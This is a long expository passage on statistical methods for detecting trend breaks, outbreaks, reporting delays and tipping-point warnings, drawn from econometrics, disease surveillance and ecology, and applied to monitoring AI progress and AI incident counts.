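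A series may also bend more than once. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method that tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on until a test fails to find another break. Each test adds another chance of error, so Boldea and Hall suggest running each at the 1 per cent level when allowing up to five breaks. This keeps the overall error rate at or below 5 per cent.

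Information criteria add a fixed penalty for each coefficient to n × ln(RSS/n), where n is the number of data points and RSS is the sum of squared residuals. The penalty is 2 in the Akaike criterion (AIC) and ln n in the Bayesian criterion (BIC). The analyst keeps the trend with the lowest total. A bend adds two coefficients, the change in slope and its date. With 16 AI models as data points, it has to reduce RSS by 22 per cent to lower the AIC and by 29 per cent to lower the BIC.

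Neither criterion guarantees a particular false-alarm rate. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* found that, in simulations, AIC gave false alarms in 52 per cent of unbroken learning curves and missed 5 per cent of real breaks, while BIC gave no false alarms but missed 48 per cent. The National Cancer Institute, by contrast, reports that BIC tends to find too many breaks in simulations of the kind of data the institute works with. Anyone using these criteria on a new kind of series should first test them on simulated series of that kind.

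### Joinpoint regression for cancer trends

The National Cancer Institute uses segmented regression to produce its published cancer trends, and after decades of practice it has cautious rules for short series. Its software, Joinpoint, usually fits joined lines to the logarithm of a rate and reports each slope as an annual percentage change.

Joinpoint originally chose the number of breaks with a permutation test. The program fits the simpler model, shuffles that model's errors among the years, adds them back to the fitted values and fits the more complex model to each shuffled version. If the more complex model improves the fit more on the real data than on nearly all of the shuffled versions, the program selects it. The National Cancer Institute's *How Joinpoint Selects the Final Model* explains that the sequence of tests keeps the chance of finding any break in an unbroken series below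 5 per cent. This guarantee fails in an autocorrelated series, because shuffling assumes that errors in successive years are independent. The default is now a weighted form of BIC, which computes much faster and handles small changes better.

The institute's Cancer Trends Progress Report doesn't use Joinpoint for series of six points or fewer, and allows at most one break in a series of 7 to 11. No break may fall within three points of either end. *Trends in incidence and mortality of lung cancer and age-period-cohort model analysis*, a study of a Chinese city from 2014 to 2024, was less strict and allowed two breaks in 11 yearly points.

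Under the institute's rules, six yearly totals from an AI incident database are too few to support any claim about a break. Monthly totals would provide more data points, but they would be noisier and often autocorrelated.

### Data that arrive one at a time

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that updates its estimates after every new observation, unlike the tests above, which analyse a finished record. It estimates the run length, which is the time since the last change, by assigning a probability to every possible run length. When a new value arrives, the method calculates how well each run length would have predicted it from the data since that run began, and shifts probability towards the run lengths that predicted it well. It also moves a set share of the probability, called the hazard rate, to a run length of zero in case a change has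 just happened.

Suppose changes come once in 20 models on average, so the hazard rate is 5 per cent. If a new score is ten times as likely after a change as under the old trend, the probability of a change rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. A second such score raises it to about 84 per cent. With a hazard rate of one in 200, the same two scores raise the probability to only about 5 and then 33 per cent. A low hazard rate corrects for searching over many possible dates, because it gives each date a small prior probability. But the analyst has to choose the rate, and the record of AI progress is too short to show how often the pace changes.

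Adams and MacKay applied the method to coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. Like AI incidents, these explosions were rare and irregular. They modeled the explosions as a Poisson process and assumed that its rate changed once every 1,000 weeks on average.

In this form, the method assumes that the average stays constant between changes. A steadily rising indicator would therefore look like a series of changes, and an analyst would have to replace the constant average with a linear trend. A single outlier can also look like a change. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts the method to allow for outliers. This version would suit benchmarks where one model has an unusual score.

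### A simulated doubling of AI progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simpler procedure than any of these. It only compares the ratio of the fitted slopes with a threshold, and does not account for the search for a break or the uncertainty in the two slopes. When the researchers ran it on real scores with a threshold of 2, it narrowly missed a break in 2024.

The researchers tested the procedure on artificial histories. In one example, they generated 600 models at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Each model's hidden capability followed a line that steepened at the start of 2027, with noise of about 0.05 units, or a month's progress at the recent pace of 0.55 units a year. Thirty benchmarks grew harder at the original pace throughout. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5 and 95 per cent. The procedure then reconstructed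 the capabilities from those scores and looked for a bend among the frontier models.

They then varied the size of the acceleration (two-, four- or eightfold), the noise and the share of models that sped up (a quarter or all). Detecting a twofold acceleration took two to three months, depending mainly on the noise. The share of models mattered less, with detection 27 per cent faster when all of them sped up than when a quarter did.

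The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time, which surprised the researchers. A fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or an eightfold one. One likely reason is the false-alarm rate, which averaged 38 per cent and ranged from 14 to 54. With so few models after the break, the fitted slope varies widely and a ratio above 2 can appear early whatever the true change is, so some of the quick detections were probably due to chance.

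Epoch AI, whose researchers led the work, says in its summary that the method can "reliably detect" a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but does not mention the false alarms. The paper reports how long detection took but not what share of real accelerations the procedure caught. Its appendix refers to different settings, including accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and a case in which only 10 per cent of models speed up. It also lacks the detailed analysis of false alarms that the main text promises. The printed equation adds noise to capabilities only before the break. That may be a misprint, but if the simulation worked that way, detection was easier than it should have been.

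Real data would be harder in other ways. The simulated change was sudden, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. In the earlier example of an index with eight new models a year, a gradual change took three times as long to detect as a sudden one. The simulation also contained no one-time jumps, so the 38 per cent figure excludes false alarms caused by them.

### What such an alarm is worth

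The share of alarms that are real depends on how common accelerations are. If 10 per cent of the periods under watch contain an acceleration and the procedure catches 90 per cent of those, then 100 out of 1,000 periods contain one and 90 of them set off the alarm. Both percentages are assumptions, since the paper gives neither. The other 900 periods produce 342 false alarms at a rate of 38 per cent, so only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21 per cent, are real.

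| Prior chance of acceleration | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 54% | 16% |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 21% |
| 10% | 90% | 14% | 42% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 30% | 90% | 38% | 50% |

The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only 10 of the 568 periods without an alarm contain an acceleration, so seeing no alarm lowers the chance of an acceleration from 10 per cent to under 2 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed hit rate. If the procedure caught only 60 per cent of accelerations, the chance would fall only to about 7 per cent.

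*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method is ad hoc and recommends using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. A 21 per cent chance of a doubling in the pace of AI progress is worth investigating. But the method would flag an acceleration in 43 per cent of periods, and investigators who find nothing four times out of five may stop looking carefully.

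The follow-up also has to use different evidence. If a second indicator had the same error rates and its errors were independent, alarms from both would raise the chance that the break is real from 21 to 38 per cent. A second index built from the same benchmarks would add much less, because a lucky run on those benchmarks would raise both indices.

A stricter threshold would help more. The researchers could use their simulations to find the slope ratio that only 5 per cent of steady histories exceed, just as the bootstrap sets thresholds for the sup-F test. Even if that cut the hit rate to 60 per cent, 57 per cent of alarms would be real. These figures assume that each period is checked once. Repeating the test every month creates more chances for a false alarm, so a monthly monitor would need an even higher threshold.

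## Alarm methods from disease surveillance

Public health agencies have run alarms on noisy counts for decades, testing thousands of series every week. In England and Wales, laboratories report infections to a national centre, which has screened the weekly totals by computer since the early 1990s. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe the output as a shortlist of organisms with unusual counts. A team of epidemiologists then decides which of them to investigate.

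Most of these methods estimate the count to expect this week if nothing has changed, then set an upper limit that the actual count would rarely exceed in that case. They differ in how much history they use and in whether they combine evidence from several weeks.

### The Farrington method

Paddy Farrington and colleagues published the best-known alarm method from disease surveillance in 1996. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, write that it is the method of choice at European public health institutes, mainly because it works on many diseases without being tuned for each.

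It starts with a regression on about five years of past counts:

log μₜ = α + βt, with variance φμₜ

Here μₜ is the expected count in week t, β is its growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and φ measures overdispersion (φ = 1 for a Poisson process). To account for seasonality, the original version uses only weekly counts from within three weeks of the same date in each earlier year, so five years of history supply 35 counts. The trend stays in the model only if it is statistically significant.

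Past outbreaks raise the regression's expected count, which can hide a new outbreak. The program therefore fits the model once and calculates how many standard deviations, s, each past count lies above its expected value. It then fits the model again, giving any count with s above 1 a weight proportional to 1/s². A count four standard deviations too high gets about a sixteenth of the normal weight.

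The upper limit for the current week is

U = μ₀ × [1 + (2/3) × z × √(φμ₀ + V)/μ₀]^(3/2)

where μ₀ is the expected count, V is the variance of that estimate, and z is 2.58 if the agency accepts a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of weeks. The powers correct for the skew of small counts, which stray further above their average than below it. Suppose the model expects 20 cases, with φ = 2 and V = 4. The limit is then about 39, so 40 cases raise an alarm. The agency ranks its alarms by how far the count exceeds the expected value, as a multiple of the distance from the expected value to the limit. A count of 44 would score 24/19.3, or about 1.2.

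The original method raised too many false alarms. It down-weighted every count more than one standard deviation above the average, which in bell-shaped data includes about one ordinary count in six, so the baseline looked lower and steadier than it was. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, revised the method to down-weight a count only if s exceeds 2.58. Their version uses every week of the five years, with a separate seasonal level for each of ten periods, and always includes a trend. Salmon and colleagues' software also leaves out the latest 26 weeks by default, so that an outbreak already under way cannot raise its own baseline.

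Enki and colleagues compared the versions on realistic data in which they knew when the outbreaks happened. To make the data, they split each real series into a baseline and a set of outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added the two together again. On 959 diseases, the original method gave false alarms in 1.63 per cent of weeks. The two revised versions, which differ only in how they calculate the limit, gave 0.76 and 0.87 per cent, though the paper is inconsistent about which version had which rate. Across all the diseases, false alarms fell from roughly 16 a week to 7 or 8.

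The revision also made the method less sensitive. The original detected 57 per cent of outbreaks, while the two new versions detected 51 and 53 per cent. For outbreaks of 11 weeks or more, the average detection delay rose from 1.3 weeks to more than 2.4 weeks. Public Health England adopted one of the revised versions despite these drawbacks.

Because of its trend term, the method tests for something close to acceleration. A count that grows at a steady percentage rate stays near its expected value and raises no alarm, but a count that outgrows its past trend eventually raises one. However, the method tests each week separately and needs years of consistent history.

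### Short histories

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for places with almost no history, such as a city about to host the Olympic Games. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, set out its three rules:

- C1 takes the average and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average.
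- C2 does the same but skips the two most recent days, so that the start of an outbreak does not enter the baseline.
- C3 takes the C2 scores for today and the two days before, subtracts 1 from each, adds up the positive results and raises an alarm above 2.

Seven counts are too few for a reliable standard deviation. If the counts for the last seven days were 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5 and 5, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.3, so C1 raises an alarm at 9. But independent events that average 5 a day have a standard deviation of 2.2, which would put the limit near 12. For normally distributed data, a limit of three standard deviations should give false alarms on 0.13 per cent of days, but C1 gives them on about 1.5 per cent because it calculates the limit from only seven days.

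A recent outbreak also distorts the baseline. When Salmon and colleagues ran C1 on weekly German counts of *Salmonella* Newport, it detected a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts. The limit then rose so high that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak straight afterwards. A permanent increase in an indicator's growth rate has a similar effect, because the faster growth becomes part of the baseline within a few periods.

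### Adding up small excesses

Cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts, which came from factory quality control, add up small excesses over time, so they can detect a lasting increase even when no single count is extreme.

Suppose an incident desk normally receives 4 reports a month and wants to know quickly if the rate has doubled to 8. For counts y that follow a Poisson process, the chart tracks

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k), where k = (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀)

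Here λ₀ is the normal rate and λ₁ is the doubled rate to detect. The reference value k is 4/ln 2, or 5.77. A count above k is more likely under the doubled rate than under the normal rate, and the reverse is true for a count below k.

| Month | Count | Count minus 5.77 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.23 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 3.23 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.23 | 6.7 |
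| 6 | 10 | 4.23 | 10.9 |

Here a sum of S means the counts since the sum was last zero are 2^S times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal rate. By month 6 that ratio is about 1,900. It overstates the evidence because the chart's starting point depends on the data, as does a breakpoint that an analyst finds by searching.

The desk therefore decides what average time between false alarms it can tolerate, then uses calculation or simulation to find the alarm limit, h, that produces this average when the true rate is 4. The table below gives the results for this chart. The last column assumes that the sum is zero when the rate doubles.

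| Alarm when the sum exceeds | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 2.1 months |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 2.6 months |
| 5 | 14 years | 3.0 months |
| 7 | about 56 years | about 4 months |

Raising the limit by one point roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds less than half a month to the detection delay. With a limit of 5, the desk would get its alarm in month 5. A rule that triggers an alarm when a single month has 10 or more reports would not have done so until month 6. That rule gives a false alarm about every 10 years and takes 3.5 months on average to detect a doubling, so it does worse than the chart on both measures.

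These figures assume that the desk knows its normal rate exactly. If it estimated the rate from 48 reports in a year, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.1 a month (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval). At that rate, a limit of 5 would give a false alarm roughly every two years instead of every 14.

*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) found that even with baselines of up to 200 periods, the actual time between false alarms varied widely around its target and fell short of it about half the time. The paper's solution is to set the alarm limit as if the normal rate were at the upper end of its confidence interval. This guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that false alarms are no more frequent than planned, but it delays detection.

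Researchers tested charts adjusted for uncertainty in the baseline on cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. The baseline covered 39 four-week periods, and many countries had few cases or none. The adjusted charts detected nine major outbreaks and gave one false alarm. Charts that ignored the uncertainty detected 14 major outbreaks but gave 12 false alarms. The researchers checked the alarms against published literature, so an outbreak that nobody wrote about would count as a false alarm.

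Small counts also rule out the common shortcut of transforming the data to look bell-shaped and then using the standard chart. Rogerson and Yamada, in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, simulated such charts, designed to give a false alarm every 500 periods. When the expected count was about 0.15 per period, the actual interval was under 100 periods.

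### From a raised level to faster growth

The chart above detects a raised level but doesn't show whether growth has sped up. Suppose expected reports start at 4 a month and grow by a steady 10 per cent a month. If each count matches its expected value, the sum starts rising in month 5, when the count first exceeds 5.77, and passes 5 in month 9, even though the growth rate hasn't changed.

To detect acceleration, the desk has to chart departures from a fitted growth trend. It estimates the trend from an earlier period and uses the trend's forecast for each month as the normal rate. The reference value for detecting twice the forecast is then 1.44 times the forecast. This value also rises by 10 per cent a month, so steady growth no longer raises the sum. Rogerson and Yamada similarly adjust their charts, using an expected count for each day that depends on the month, whether it falls on a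 weekend, and a time trend. Salmon and colleagues' software has a version for overdispersed counts with a trend and a seasonal cycle.

If growth then rises from 10 to 20 per cent a month, the ratio of the new path to the old one grows by only about 9 per cent a month. The expected count doesn't exceed the reference value until the fifth month, and it reaches twice the old trend after eight months. The desk could set the chart to detect a smaller departure, but it would then need a higher limit to keep false alarms equally rare. A one-time jump also sets off this chart. The desk can tell the two apart by dividing each count by the old trend, since the ratio keeps rising after an acceleration but stays level after a jump.

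The desk also has to decide how often to refit the trend. Fricker and colleagues refit theirs every day to a sliding window of recent data, which works for outbreaks that pass within two weeks. During a lasting acceleration, the refitted trend would gradually match the faster growth, and departures from it would shrink to zero. The desk should therefore keep the old trend fixed until somebody has reviewed it.

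Analysts can also estimate the growth rate directly. The epidemic growth rate, r, is the slope of the logarithm of the expected count, the same quantity as β in the Farrington regression. Growth per period is e^r − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2/r. The standard error of r is approximately

√(φ / Σμₜ(t − t̄)²)

where t̄ is the average date, weighted by the expected counts. Weekly counts of 20, 24, 29, 35, 42 and 50 grow by 20 per cent a week, with r = 0.18 and a doubling time of 3.8 weeks. If φ is 2, the standard error is 0.06, and the 95 per cent interval for the doubling time runs from 2.3 to 11 weeks.

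Detecting an acceleration means comparing two estimates of the growth rate. Over the next six weeks, growth would have to rise from 20 to about 37 per cent a week for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. The counts would show the increase in cases much sooner.

### How well the alarms work

*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) is the largest published comparison. It covers 21 methods, run on 231,000 simulated weekly series with different trends, seasonal patterns and amounts of noise. The table gives a selection of the results, and its last column is the share of alarm weeks that fell within an outbreak.

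| Method | False-alarm rate | Outbreaks detected | Detected in first week | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% | 58% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| Seasonal negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 45% | 36% | 68% |
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 57% | 21% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54% | 9% | 25% |
| CUSUM with a fitted baseline | 44% | 84% | 74% | 10% |

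Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that no method was good enough to monitor a large system reliably. The methods with few false alarms missed about half the outbreaks, and those that detected most outbreaks would have raised more false alarms than epidemiologists could handle. False alarms were 2.75 times as frequent in series with a rising trend, after adjusting for the other features of the data. This matters for AI indicators because most of them are growing.

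Fricker and colleagues found CUSUM charts clearly better than the EARS rules, although the charts perform very poorly in this table. The settings explain much of the difference. Bédubourg and Le Strat used a software package's default limits for every series. Fricker and colleagues adjusted every method to give one false alarm per 100 days on average before comparing detection. In one of their tests, with medium-sized outbreaks lasting 15 days, the EARS rules C1 and C2 detected between 25 and 35 per cent of outbreaks. A CUSUM chart of departures from a 56-day trend detected nearly 80 per cent.

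C1 and C2 were up to a day or two faster in some of these tests, but the average delay covers only the outbreaks that each method detected. A method that detects only the obvious outbreaks can therefore look fast. *Syndromic surveillance*, another simulation study, shows the same pattern. In one setting, C1 detected 57 per cent of outbreaks after an average of 5.4 days, while a method that modelled trend and season detected 71 per cent after 6.4 days.

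Outbreaks were even harder to detect in daily data from a real city. Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) added simulated outbreaks to New York emergency-department records in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. When false alarms were limited to 5 per cent of days without an outbreak, the best of six methods for single time series detected 19 per cent of the simulated outbreaks.

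These detection rates probably understate how often the methods would detect a lasting acceleration. A method can detect an outbreak only until it ends, but it has a new chance to detect a continuing acceleration every week, as the gap from the old trend widens. This doesn't apply to the false-alarm rates, which come from periods without outbreaks.

### Rare events

When most months have no events, analysts can chart the time between events instead of monthly counts. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) points out that this also removes a delay. Each event provides a measurement as soon as it happens, whereas a monthly count is complete only when the month ends.

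If events follow a Poisson process with an average gap of θ days, a gap shorter than L = −θ ln(1 − α) occurs by chance with probability α. Suppose serious incidents normally occur 100 days apart on average, and a safety office accepts one false alarm every ten years. It can raise an alarm whenever two incidents fall within 2.8 days of each other. If the rate quadruples and the average gap drops to 25 days, this rule still takes 238 days on average to raise an alarm, because few gaps are that short even at the higher rate.

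Waiting for several events works better. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes a chart of the total time taken by a fixed number of events. If the office adds up gaps in groups of four, which usually total 400 days, it can raise an alarm whenever a group totals less than 181 days. False alarms are as rare as before, but the average time to detect a quadrupled rate drops to about 108 days.

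A neonatal intensive care unit used this kind of chart to track blood infections. According to *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Control a Gram-negative Sepsis Outbreak*, the gap between cases was 18–42 days in the summer of 2021, fell to 5–16 days from September, and rose to 31–52 days after the staff changed their practices.

Such charts assume a constant normal rate, so steadily growing use of a product would eventually trigger an alarm. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025), which deals with pipeline accidents, instead uses a Poisson process whose normal rate can change. One way to account for a changing rate is to measure each gap between events by the number of events the trend predicted in that time. If the expected rate has doubled since last year, a gap of 50 days now counts the same as a gap of 100 days then. Gaps that are still too short after this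 adjustment show that events are happening faster than the trend predicted.

### Watching many series at once

A desk that splits its reports by type of harm, country or company runs many alarms at once. With 20 independent series, each giving a false alarm every 14 years, the desk will get a false alarm about every eight months. To return to one every 14 years overall, each series could give a false alarm only once in about 270 years. On the chart for 4 reports a month, the limit would rise from 5 to about 9.3, and the average time to detect a doubling would rise from three months to five.

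The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate among the series. Rogerson and Yamada used it to monitor daily visits for chest infections in 287 districts around Boston. They wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm in 303 days, so each district's chart had to average 1.7 million days, or about 4,600 years, between false alarms. Even so, 58 districts raised an alarm in 1999. Visits across the region had risen from 33.4 to 36.8 a day, so many of the alarms probably reflected one widespread increase.

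Correcting for the number of series is too strict when the series move together, because there are then fewer independent chances of a false alarm. When Rogerson and Yamada combined each district with its neighbours, the overlapping series behaved like about 160 independent ones. Series of AI incident reports would overlap in the same way if, for example, one event was counted under both fraud and deepfakes.

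An agency can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of its alarms that are false, rather than try to prevent every false alarm. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* does this with Poisson CUSUM charts and reports faster detection. The approach suits a team that investigates a list of alarms each month and can accept that one in ten is false.

### Reports that arrive late

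The latest counts in most series are too low because some reports have yet to arrive. For example, a database might receive reports of 50 per cent of incidents in the month they happen, 80 per cent by the end of the next month and all of them a month later.

| Month of incident | True count | Share known so far | Count shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months ago | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Last month | 50 | 80% | 40 |
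| This month | 62 | 50% | 31 |

Incidents are growing by about 25 per cent a month, but the database shows no growth and then a sharp fall. The simplest remedy is to compare counts taken the same length of time after each month began. At the end of their respective months, the three counts were 20, 25 and 31, which gives the right growth rate as long as the reporting delay doesn't change.

Faster reporting can make incidents seem to increase when they haven't. Suppose 50 incidents happen every month, and the share known in the first month jumps from 50 to 80 per cent, with the rest known a month later. First-month counts rise from 25 to 40. Counting by the date a report arrives doesn't help either, because the old backlog arrives together with the faster new reports. The monthly total rises from 50 to 65 for one month, then returns to 50. A new automated search of news stories could produce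 this kind of surge in an AI incident database.

Nowcasting estimates how many incidents have already happened, including those not yet reported. It starts with a table that has a row for each month of occurrence and a column for each length of reporting delay. Older rows are complete, but the most recent ones have blanks on the right because some reports haven't arrived yet. Epidemiologists call the filled cells the reporting triangle. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* uses the complete rows to estimate the share of cases reported within each delay. Dividing a recent month's count by the share expected so far gives an estimate of its final total. In the example, the shares are 0.8 and 0.5, so dividing 40 by 0.8 and 31 by 0.5 recovers the true counts of 50 and 62.

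A Bayesian nowcast estimates the trend and the delays together. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* combines a model of the expected number of cases on each day, λₜ, with a model of the probability, pₜ,d, that a case from that day takes d days to be reported. The expected number in each cell of the triangle is λₜ × pₜ,d. The method finds combinations of trend and delays that fit the filled cells and uses them to predict the blanks, which gives a range of plausible totals for each day. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* builds on a similar method that insurers developed to estimate claims still to come. *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden* adds other data series that change before deaths do.

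Researchers can measure a nowcast's accuracy by running it on the data available at some past date and comparing the result with the final count. Any method that uses only the reports has limited accuracy. In the example, even if the desk knows the delays exactly and incidents follow a Poisson process, the 31 reports received this month imply a total between about 47 and 77. Last month's total was about 50, so the change could be anything from a slight fall to growth of more than half.

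Uncertainty about the delay widens the range further. If 60 per cent, rather than 50, of this month's incidents were already known, the same 31 reports would imply a total of 52 and almost no growth. Smoothing can reduce the noise, but smoothing that pulls each month's estimate towards the previous month's will tend to underestimate a sudden rise. The newest counts have the most influence on an estimate of acceleration and are the least certain, so an analyst should repeat the test once the late reports are in.

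Nowcasting corrects for late reports, but not for counts that change because people look harder. During a German outbreak of dangerous *E. coli* in 2011, reported cases of campylobacter, a different gut infection, also rose. Salmon and colleagues attribute this to doctors testing more patients. The reporting system recorded only positive results, so the analysts could not divide cases by the number of tests. Instead, they added a term to their model for the weeks of heightened awareness.

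### Applying the methods to AI

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies one of these methods, the CUSUM chart, to AI. It uses the charts to detect when the data entering a system no longer resemble the data the system was built for. The charts have a reference value half a standard deviation above the normal average and a limit of four standard deviations. Monitoring input data is easier than monitoring incidents because a running system produces a steady stream of measurements without reporting delays.

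For incident counts, a CUSUM chart around a fixed growth trend is the most suitable of these methods, since few AI series have the five years of consistent history that the Farrington method uses. Weekly counts would also be better than monthly ones, which *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against when the aim is early detection. Nowcasting would require a database compiled from news stories and submissions to record both when an incident happened and when its entry was added. If it keeps only the first date, nobody can later reconstruct how incomplete the latest counts were at the time.

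## Warning signs before a tipping point

Disease surveillance alarms go off once a count has started to rise. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for an earlier sign in how a system fluctuates while its average still looks normal. Their theory is about tipping points, thresholds beyond which a small push causes a large change that is hard to reverse, as when a clear lake turns murky with algae.

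### Critical slowing down

A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. As it nears a tipping point, the forces that pull it back weaken and it returns more slowly. Researchers call this critical slowing down. The simplest model of it is

dy = −ry dt + s dW

where y is the distance from the usual state, r is the recovery rate and s is the strength of the random shocks dW. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the formulas for the fluctuations that result:

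Variance = s²/(2r)

Autocorrelation over an interval d = exp(−rd)

Both rise as r falls towards zero.

| Recovery rate, r | Time to recover halfway | Variance | Autocorrelation between successive periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 periods | 0.5 s² | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 periods | 2.5 s² | 0.82 |

A drop in r from 1 to 0.2 therefore makes the variance five times as large, even if the average hasn't changed. To look for this, an analyst removes any slow trend from the series, slides a window along what remains and calculates the variance and autocorrelation in each window. Kendall's τ then measures how consistently each one rises. It is the share of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower.

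Some researchers go further and extrapolate r to zero to predict when the system will tip. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) explains why the predicted date depends on the kind of tipping point. At a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation, a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. If the pressure on the system grows steadily, r² falls in a straight line as the fold approaches. For example, if r drops from 1 to 0.8 in two years, r² drops from 1 to 0.64 and would reach zero in another 3.6 years. At a Hopf bifurcation, where the system begins to oscillate, r itself falls in a straight line, so with the same two readings it would reach zero in another eight years.

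### Clusters near the epidemic threshold

An infection slows down in a similar way as it approaches the point where it can sustain itself. Its reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. When R is below 1, every outbreak dies out. One imported case leads on average to R further cases, then R², then R³, so the average cluster size is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average cluster is 2 cases when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 20 when R is 0.95. A health agency could therefore see imported cases cause larger and larger clusters before an epidemic is possible. If imported cases arrive at a steady rate, the autocorrelation between one generation of cases and the next equals R, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the average cluster grows from 2 to 10 cases.

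Cluster sizes also vary most near the threshold. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of cluster size is √(R/(1 − R)³), which is 2 when R is 0.5 but 30 when R is 0.9. With only 20 clusters and a true R of 0.9, an agency could easily find an average size of 3 or 17 instead of the expected 10, and estimate R at anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.94. The agency also has to trace who infected whom, and few incident databases would allow that.

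### Experiments

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, suggested that the same warning signals might appear in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. The best evidence for them comes from experiments, where researchers know what pushed the system and when. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison, which helps to rule out the weather as the cause of any signals. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But the change was already under way when they appeared, so the real warning time was shorter than that.

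*Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) argues that slowing down should also precede extinction when a worsening environment drives a population to a tipping point. The laboratory study had replicates, which matters because a single lake or historical collapse could show rising variance by chance.

### Missed transitions and false alarms

Du Plessis and colleagues list the conditions under which slowing down should give a warning. The system must drift slowly towards a point where its usual state loses stability, and the pressure on it must keep changing in the same direction. The random shocks must be small and simple, and the data must be frequent and accurate enough to measure recovery.

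Some abrupt changes involve no slow drift. A large shock can push a system into a different state while its recovery rate stays the same. Rapid outside change can also outrun a system's ability to adjust, even if its usual state never loses stability. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) says that researchers may never be able to detect purely random transitions in advance. For rapid change, Du Plessis and colleagues suggest using a model of the system to calculate how far it is from the boundary between recovery and collapse. This requires a reliable model and a forecast of the outside pressure, both of which the generic signals were supposed to make unnecessary. Even a slow approach to a fold may give little notice. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in complex systems the usual signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

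Variance can also rise with no tipping point nearby, because the formula contains s as well as r. If the shocks double in strength, the variance quadruples. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on s, so analysts usually look for a rise in both. But *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that both can rise in a system with no tipping point if successive shocks are correlated and their pattern changes over time. Analysts can model that correlation, or compare the real series with artificial ones that have the same overall autocorrelation but no loss of stability, but both methods depend on how accurately the noise is modeled.

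Testing the signals on famous past collapses can mislead researchers. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They kept all conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, yet 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole. A population collapses by chance only after a run of steps in the same direction, and such a run raises both statistics.

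These warnings were false even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the warning each population was still being pulled back towards its usual size and was unlikely to collapse. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments, which avoid the bias because researchers analyse every run. They also fitted a specific model of an approaching fold to the 266 populations. It gave no false warnings, although they caution that this doesn't make it immune to the problem.

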